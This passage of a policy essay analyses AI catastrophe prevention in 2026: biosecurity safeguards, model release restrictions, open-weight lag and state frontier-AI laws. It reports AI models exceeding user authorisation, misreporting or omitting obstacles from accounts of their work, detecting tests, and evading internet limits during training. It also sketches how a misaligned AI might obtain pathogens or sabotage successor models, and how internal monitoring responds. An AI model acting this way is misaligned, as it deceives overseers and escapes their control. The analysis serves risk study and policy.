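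*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned to principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence in order to set an example of safe practice, and that this pushed others to race too. He considered even the best of that practice woefully inadequate.

Governments have agreed on much less. In September the United States and China decided to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The November chip rule came out on the day Trump left for another meeting with Xi (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). There, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it (Veja, *O pedido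 de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit the models either country trains.

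## What biosecurity safeguards prevent

Biosecurity safeguards try to stop a person who asks an AI model for help with a pathogen, or to limit the deaths if that person succeeds. Chip controls don't address this threat when the model already exists. AI companies run some of the safeguards, while DNA suppliers, hospitals and health agencies that may have nothing to do with AI run others.

Before training, an AI company can remove papers on dangerous biology from the data so that the model never learns what is in them. It can then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers can block dangerous questions and answers. The company can also check who its customers are, so that it can give a vaccine laboratory answers it withholds from anonymous users.

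Someone who gets past these safeguards still has only information. Building a virus from its genetic sequence takes DNA, which laboratories often order online. Before shipping an order, a supplier can compare it with a list of sequences of concern and check who the buyer is. If a pathogen spreads anyway, early detection, vaccines and well-prepared hospitals reduce deaths.

None of these layers is reliable alone. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal found that chatbots had answered detailed questions about biological weapons, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. OpenAI replied that its safety measures had become significantly stronger. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can be enough and suggests combining restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence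 and response.

Safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If refusals, classifiers, customer checks and DNA screening each stop half of the attempts that reach them, only one attempt in 16 gets past all four. If a person downloads an open-weight model, only DNA screening is left, and half of the attempts get through. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data may hold up better in a downloaded model, because the model never learned it, though further training could put some of it back.

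### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the most direct estimate of how much the layers of safeguards reduce risk. In this 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top general forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

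The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. Adding safeguards lowered that estimate to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. The safeguards would save an average of 850 lives a year if each epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, or 85,000 if the average epidemic killed 10 million.

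These figures are judgements, since nobody has observed a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza. The question also covered several safeguards together, so the answers don't show how much DNA screening would achieve alone. Major economies had to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders, and AI companies had to protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights closed, although open-weight models are already in wide use.

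The experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most participants thought that models wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Given that result, the median expert's answers, taken literally, would put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%. That estimate depends on whether a high score on a written test means that a model can help somebody at a laboratory bench.

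### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work through five tasks on their own. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

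Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The rest of the data looks slightly better for AI. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, but it probably didn't triple it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

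So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had also supplied the materials, simplified the work and split it into separate tasks, so even the nine people who succeeded hadn't shown that they could carry out a whole project.

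The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured the danger that company safeguards are meant to remove, not how well they remove it. If models add little to what a novice can do, blocking their answers prevents little harm, at least for now.

The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

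Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (The question covered accidents as well as attacks, and counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people.)

The starting figure of 0.3% is odd because o3 had already matched the top virologists by the time of this survey, and the experts in the earlier study had said that would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels were different, but the second doesn't seem to have thought the test mattered nearly as much. I would treat any forecast of the risk from AI reaching a given capability as very rough.

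### What has changed since mid-2025

Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because models and users are both improving. There is now some evidence about how much the age of the models affected their result.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) worked with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio to review the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task that began with a planning step needing only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the first part of the plan right. According to the notebooks, only 29 had started lab work with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded.

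The choice of denominator affects the explanation for what held the novices back. Twelve out of 56 is a success rate of 21%, which suggests that poor laboratory skills were the main obstacle. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, which suggests that bad advice from the models was responsible for much of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The 41% may overstate how well novices would do with good advice, since people who planned well may also have been better at the bench. It also comes from a reanalysis of old data. No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026, so nobody knows how large the effect is now.

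Tests on computers suggest a larger effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents match or beat human experts at tasks that combine biology and software, and that one model wrote and ran a procedure on a laboratory robot. If robots take over more of the manual lab work, a novice's lack of practice will matter less.

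Biologists disagree about how much AI already adds to the risk of biological misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. According to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the risk, though models built specially for biology could change that.

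The forecasters in Parry's survey expected slow change. Their median guess was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

### The June letter and the November policy

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. They also wanted suppliers to keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening, and they wanted the same checks on machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published the text (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*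 (2026)).

In the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company heads warn that AI is making bioweapons "too easy" to create. The letter it reports on is more careful, calling the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and describing a real possibility that knowledge barriers will erode. The same people may be more worried in private. When Axios' *Behind the Curtain* asked AI leaders which risk troubled them most, almost all named a killer pathogen, though Axios adds that this isn't a likely scenario.

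The letter's proposal would impose no new duty on AI developers, so it's easy for AI companies to support. But leaders of several DNA companies also signed, although the rule would fall on their industry. Other signatories include Dean Ball and Sayash Kapoor, who considers AI takeover speculative. The signatories wrote, "Support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI."

On 5 November, without waiting for Congress, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details. Suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening software, whereas the 2024 rules relied on suppliers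 to vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The screening requirement is tied to federal research grants, which a terrorist is unlikely to hold. It doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two existing bills into a law covering every supplier.

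王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports three researchers' comments to Science about the policy. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to abuse, and hoped it would push suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about its effect in other countries, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may have to adopt American rules.

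Gronvall also sees screening as one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Britain is trying to pay for both kinds of work. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

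### Whether an engineered pandemic could end humanity

All of these safeguards serve the aim of preventing mass casualties. How much they also help prevent extinction depends partly on whether a pandemic could kill everyone, or do damage from which humanity never recovered.

The case against a pandemic causing human extinction is that the last survivors would be very hard to reach. Some people live on remote islands or work on submarines and polar bases. People also vary in how badly a disease affects them, and they would hide from one another once they understood the danger. Few attackers would want extinction either, since a state wants its own population to live and most terrorists have a cause that needs living supporters. The counterargument is that a designed pathogen might not have the limits of natural ones, and that famine and the collapse of medicine could kill many people who survived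 the disease.

Ord's estimate of a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics this century looks high beside the forecasts of ordinary epidemics. If the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

For Ord to be right as well, a pandemic would have to destroy humanity's future in more than one in nine of the centuries that had such an epidemic. At 1.5% a year, the chance of an epidemic over a century is 78%, and the share falls to about one in 26. Ord may expect the danger to grow well beyond what anyone forecasts for 2028; otherwise the two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile.

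The earlier invented example for comparing rankings assumed that only one misuse catastrophe in 1,000 would cause extinction. Raising that share to one in nine would move biosecurity from last place to fourth on the extinction score. Biosecurity would rank first only if nearly a third of misuse catastrophes caused extinction, which even someone who accepts Ord's figure might find hard to believe.

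The two aims also favour different pandemic defences. A vaccine that protects 90% of people is very good for preventing mass casualties, but preventing extinction may depend more on keeping some people uninfected and able to keep growing food. The refuges that Shulman and Thornley discuss would serve that purpose.

### A route that a hostile AI might use

Biosecurity could also help prevent extinction by making it harder for a misaligned AI system to obtain a pathogen. A system that aimed to kill people, or to leave them too weak to resist it, would need a way to act on the physical world. It might try to get a pathogen made by ordering the DNA itself, or by using payment or deception to get someone else to do so.

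Refusals block requests from users, so they wouldn't stop a model carrying out its own plan for a biological attack. A DNA supplier's check doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, and a vaccine works against a virus whether a person or an AI designed it. Barnett and Scher include pathogen screening among their defences against an escaped AI system, and it fits Kapoor and Narayanan's idea of resilience equally well.

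| Safeguard | Person using a company's model | Person using a downloaded model | Misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps little if the system can find or work out what is missing |
| Refusals | Help | Easy to remove | Don't help |
| Classifiers | Help | Don't help | Help only if the developer also runs them on the system's own work |
| Customer checks by the AI company | Help | Don't help | Don't help |
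| DNA screening | Helps | Helps | Helps if the system needs to order DNA |
| Public-health defences | Help | Help | Help |

The value of this depends on how often a takeover would rely on a pathogen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system attempts a takeover, that 10% of attempts would fail without a pathogen, and that better biosecurity stops 5% of those. The chance of takeover then falls by 0.05 percentage points, the same as the figure for biosecurity in the earlier example. If 50% of attempts needed a pathogen and biosecurity stopped 20% of those, the chance would fall by 1 percentage point, twice the figure for alignment research in that example.

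I find the low figure more plausible for a very capable system. It would have other routes, such as hacking or persuasion, and it might get around defences designed for human attackers. It might also need people for a while, since somebody has to run the power stations and chip factories until machines can. The argument is stronger for a hostile system that is only moderately capable. A pathogen is one of the few weapons that lets a weak attacker do enormous damage, so blocking that route could leave such a system with no effective means of attack.

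For a funder who cares only about preventing extinction, another year spent improving a chatbot's refusals does almost nothing. DNA screening and pandemic defences do something, though probably less per dollar than the best work on preventing AI takeover. A funder who wants to prevent mass casualties also has reason to pay for company safeguards, but AI companies already have to pay for those to sell their models. Both funders would probably do more good by funding work that no AI company controls, beginning with a screening law that covers private buyers and enough funding for NIST to enforce existing rules.

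## What restricting model release prevents

How a developer releases a model determines which safeguards it can still use afterwards. Developers have four main options.

| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff and the company's own AI agents | Watch, limit or stop all use |
| Vetted customers | Partners the company has chosen | Check identities, log requests, end anyone's access |
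| Public access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Filter answers, ban users, improve the safeguards, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Almost nothing |

A developer can combine these options. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model, to ordinary subscribers but blocks more of the riskier cybersecurity requests by default, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A developer can also switch from one option to another. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, listed GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on cybersecurity.

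Only the last option is irreversible. An open model may still refuse some requests, but its refusals are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* just asked again. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

### When limits on capability are justified

Release restrictions also block honest users. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) propose a framework for deciding when restrictions are justified despite this. It starts from what they call the misuse chain, which has three stages: someone gains access to a dangerous capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces consequences while the victims seek a remedy.

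Governments and companies can act at any stage. For fake sexual images, they could stop an image generator from making them, keep them off social media, or prosecute the people who make them. Anderljung and Hazell call the first measure a capabilities intervention, and restricting a model's release is another.

Measures early in the chain tend to block more legitimate use, a problem they call the misuse-use tradeoff. In their summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they give the example of a model that may not write anything about violence, which would be useless for analysing many novels. They therefore prefer to act later in the chain where that works. Limits on capability are most justified when some or all of these conditions hold:

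- The possible harm is especially severe.
- Measures at the later stages do too little by themselves.
- Someone can restrict the capability without blocking much legitimate use.

*Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a later version of the paper, applies the framework to designing new toxins, making harmful images and automating phishing. The toxin example shows why the first condition matters. Researchers used a drug-discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

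A pandemic pathogen easily satisfies the first condition. It partly satisfies the second. Prosecution comes too late and may not deter someone willing to die, but DNA screening and vaccines can still help. Whether it satisfies the third depends on the type of release, because customer checks work only while the company runs the model. The case for restricting models is much weaker for phishing, as Kapoor and Narayanan argued.

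The chain begins with a person getting access, so it doesn't describe a misaligned model, which already has its own capabilities. Of the measures Anderljung and Hazell discuss, not developing such a model at all would deal with it most directly.

### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to critical industry partners because of its hacking ability. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, summarising Ars Technica's account of AISI's tests, says that comparable capabilities may already be emerging in other leading models. AISI found some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, and OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.5 before the end of that month.

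Anthropic's partners therefore had a short head start in finding and fixing flaws. GPT-5.5 wasn't an open model, though, so OpenAI could still monitor and ban its users. Vetting was also imperfect, since unauthorized contractors got access to Mythos Preview through the flaw described earlier.

*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September and kept its most dangerous cyber functions from ordinary users. The company had rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws and attack well-defended systems without a person guiding each step.

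A later AISI test shows the kind of hacking ability that such restrictions withhold. AISI switched off the safeguards on several OpenAI models and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, typically in 42.6 hours and for $429. GPT-6.2 Astra also always succeeded, in 15.4 hours and for $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier than AISI intended, so the result doesn't mean that either model could break into any real company.

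Restrictions also make models less useful to legitimate users. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it tightened the default limits and acknowledged that they would hinder some honest research into security flaws. Infobae reports that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for cyber tasks that OpenAI permits, although its underlying abilities are greater. In OpenAI's tests on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

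OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over misalignment. In tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

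This decision kept an unreliable agent off customers' computers, where it could have deleted files or taken actions nobody asked for. Vetting customers would have helped little, because the danger didn't depend on their intentions.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report, says that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its accounts of its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a more favourable result from an outside test, in which the model cheated to get a better score in only 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. But if a model can tell that it is being tested, good results are weaker evidence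 of how it will behave elsewhere, and a release decision based on them is less reliable.

### How much time restriction buys

Because the leading companies keep their weights private, terrorists can't download the best models and must wait for an open model to catch up. The lag between closed and open models therefore roughly measures how long restricting release delays terrorists' access.

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models it had tested in 2025. More recently, in October, Barry measured GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in *Open-weight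 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the general ability of open and closed models on 3 December, using a different index from Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days |
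| Raschka | General, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models are still three or four months behind overall, and probably about six months behind in cyber. Differences of a month or so between these estimates mean little, because the methods differ and the lag grows every day until another open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot, its Chinese developer, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later.

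The true lag may be longer. Raschka points out that companies may reach a score privately well before they release a model. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost half. The post notes that this estimate may be too high, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, which may make those models perform worse.

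The lag also depends on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, which show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind on a test of turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

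Open models are already good enough to do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet received.

None of these studies measured the lag in biology, the field that matters most for mass casualties, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. If the biology lag is similar, and a widespread dangerous capability leads to 100,000 expected deaths a year (the invented figure used earlier), a three-month delay would prevent 25,000 expected deaths and a seven-month delay about 58,000.

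Defenders could save more lives by using the delay to prepare, but many defences take longer than three to seven months to put in place. A delay of that length starting in December 2026 would end between March and July 2027, before the White House's DNA-screening policy takes full effect in October 2027.

If a competitor publishes a comparable model, a company that withholds its own gains less time than the full lag between closed and open models. Open developers may also shorten the lag by training their models on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against distillation. Releasing a model only to vetted partners gives other developers fewer answers to copy, which might lengthen the lag, but it also withholds the model from everyone else.

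### Harm before release

A misaligned model can cause harm before its developer releases it. The breach of Hugging Face came from an internal test, and in September another OpenAI model got around limits on its internet access during training. This is the main weakness of release restrictions as a way to prevent extinction.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra didn't remove this danger either. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That training might correct the model's behaviour, but it could also teach the model to behave well only when it recognises a test.

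People who fear AI takeover worry most about developers using a model to help build its successor, which is also largely an internal use. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can contribute to improving AI systems. A developer can use such a model this way whether or not the public has access, so any sabotage could happen long before any decision about release.

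Developers can restrict internal use much as they restrict release. Before OpenAI let more of its staff use GPT-6.2 Astra for programming, it tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems more thoroughly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. thezvi gives OpenAI some credit for the extra monitoring and alignment checks but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

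In the earlier invented example, release restrictions reduced the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points. If extending them to internal use increased that reduction to 0.3 points, their extinction score would triple from 0.05 to 0.15, almost as high as the score for weight security. Their threshold score would rise from 0.55 to 0.75, moving them from last place to third. A funder who wants to prevent extinction should therefore care more about who can use a model inside the company, and for what, than about when customers get it.

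Restricting public release still helps prevent takeover somewhat. A released agent runs in many more places and may have access to banks, hospitals and power companies, so a hidden fault could do more damage. Open weights are worse because nobody can retire a misaligned model that thousands of people have copied. Barnett and Scher's concern about enforcing a halt also applies.

But if companies stop releasing their best models and keep using them for research, outsiders will know less about what those models can do. A rule against release could therefore hide the riskiest systems unless outside evaluators can examine them inside the company.

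### The case for openness

Safety researchers outside the companies need open weights for some of their work. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on them. Many of the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier also required them, because researchers had to retrain models or alter their internal activity.

These researchers may usually be able to manage with models a few months old. That is reasonable for studying how bad training data changes a model, but less so for studying a problem that appears only in the most capable models. For those, a developer could let selected researchers work on the weights inside its own secure systems. Because the developer might refuse its critics, an independent body would be better placed to choose the researchers.

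Openness can also help defenders, as the resilience argument holds and as Hugging Face found during the breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

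The usual compromise is vetted access, which gives strong models to defenders but not to attackers. It helps only defenders the company has approved before an attack begins, and small organisations are the least likely to be approved. The argument that strong models help defenders is even weaker for pathogens, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months however good the defenders' AI is, while installing an existing software fix takes minutes.

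The third argument is that restricted access concentrates power. A company that offers its strongest model only to vetted customers decides which businesses and governments can use it for defense or attack. It can also raise prices, change the model or end a customer's access. A government that controls the company can do the same. TensorFeed, an AI news site, notes that the federal government can have a closed model switched off in an evening by sending a letter. People who have downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the developer or the government decides.

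Restricting model release matters for both aims because a government might use AI to kill many people or to seize power permanently. Restrictions may therefore make terrorism less likely but a seizure of power more likely.

The reply is that open weights are a weak defence against a seizure of power. The people resisting it would have models at least three months old and far fewer chips to run them on. If AI had begun to speed up AI research, three months could be a decisive lead, and that is also when a small group would have the best chance of taking control. Open weights would also help a would-be dictator without an AI company. They do more to protect people from losing access to AI than from someone with much stronger AI.

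Giving the public access to a model with safeguards concentrates power less than restricting it to internal or vetted users, and can still stop terrorists from misusing it. It doesn't limit what the company's leaders or a government can do with the unrestricted version. Limiting them would still require the independently enforced controls on insiders discussed under weight security.

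## Casualty thresholds in AI laws

People usually look to the law to enforce controls on a company's own leaders. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws on frontier models. All three use a casualty threshold to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for. The threshold is a minimum number of deaths or injuries, or a minimum dollar amount of damage.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of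 practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

### What each text counts as catastrophic

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count together, so one death and 50 serious injuries would be enough. In an earlier draft, the casualty threshold was more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

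| Text | Status in December 2026 | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
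| EU code | Voluntary | No number | No number |

Crossing the threshold isn't enough by itself. Under the three state laws, the harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
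- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first covers misuse, and the other two cover a model that acts without human direction or escapes control. New York and Illinois both copied California's definition almost word for word, New York in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

All three exclude harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere and harm from the lawful activity of the federal government. The second exclusion matters to anyone who worries that a government might use AI to seize power permanently, because a government can often make its own actions lawful.

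The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was broader than the later laws in some ways. It covered crimes by a model acting with "limited" human oversight, whereas the later laws cover only crimes with "no meaningful" oversight. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity, so a court could have applied it to disasters that nobody had foreseen.

The EU code has no casualty threshold. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code's definition of loss of control, given earlier, doesn't require deaths or injuries.

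### What developers must do

Most duties in the state laws apply before anything goes wrong, because the threshold defines a risk that the developer must manage. A company covered by all of SB 53's duties must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This requirement partly addresses the objection that rules that apply at release come too late, although the state can't use the summaries to order a company to stop.

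These duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Smaller companies that pass the training threshold must still report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
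| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois audit date and penalties come from the version the state Senate passed, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

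SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down completely. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it set penalties as a percentage of the model's training cost. Since it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first such violation would have been more than $10 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

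The EU code is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 on this point, because its signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

### Four invented cases

Planning duties apply whether or not a disaster happens. The harder question is which events a developer must report. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all define a "critical safety incident" as one of these:

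- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
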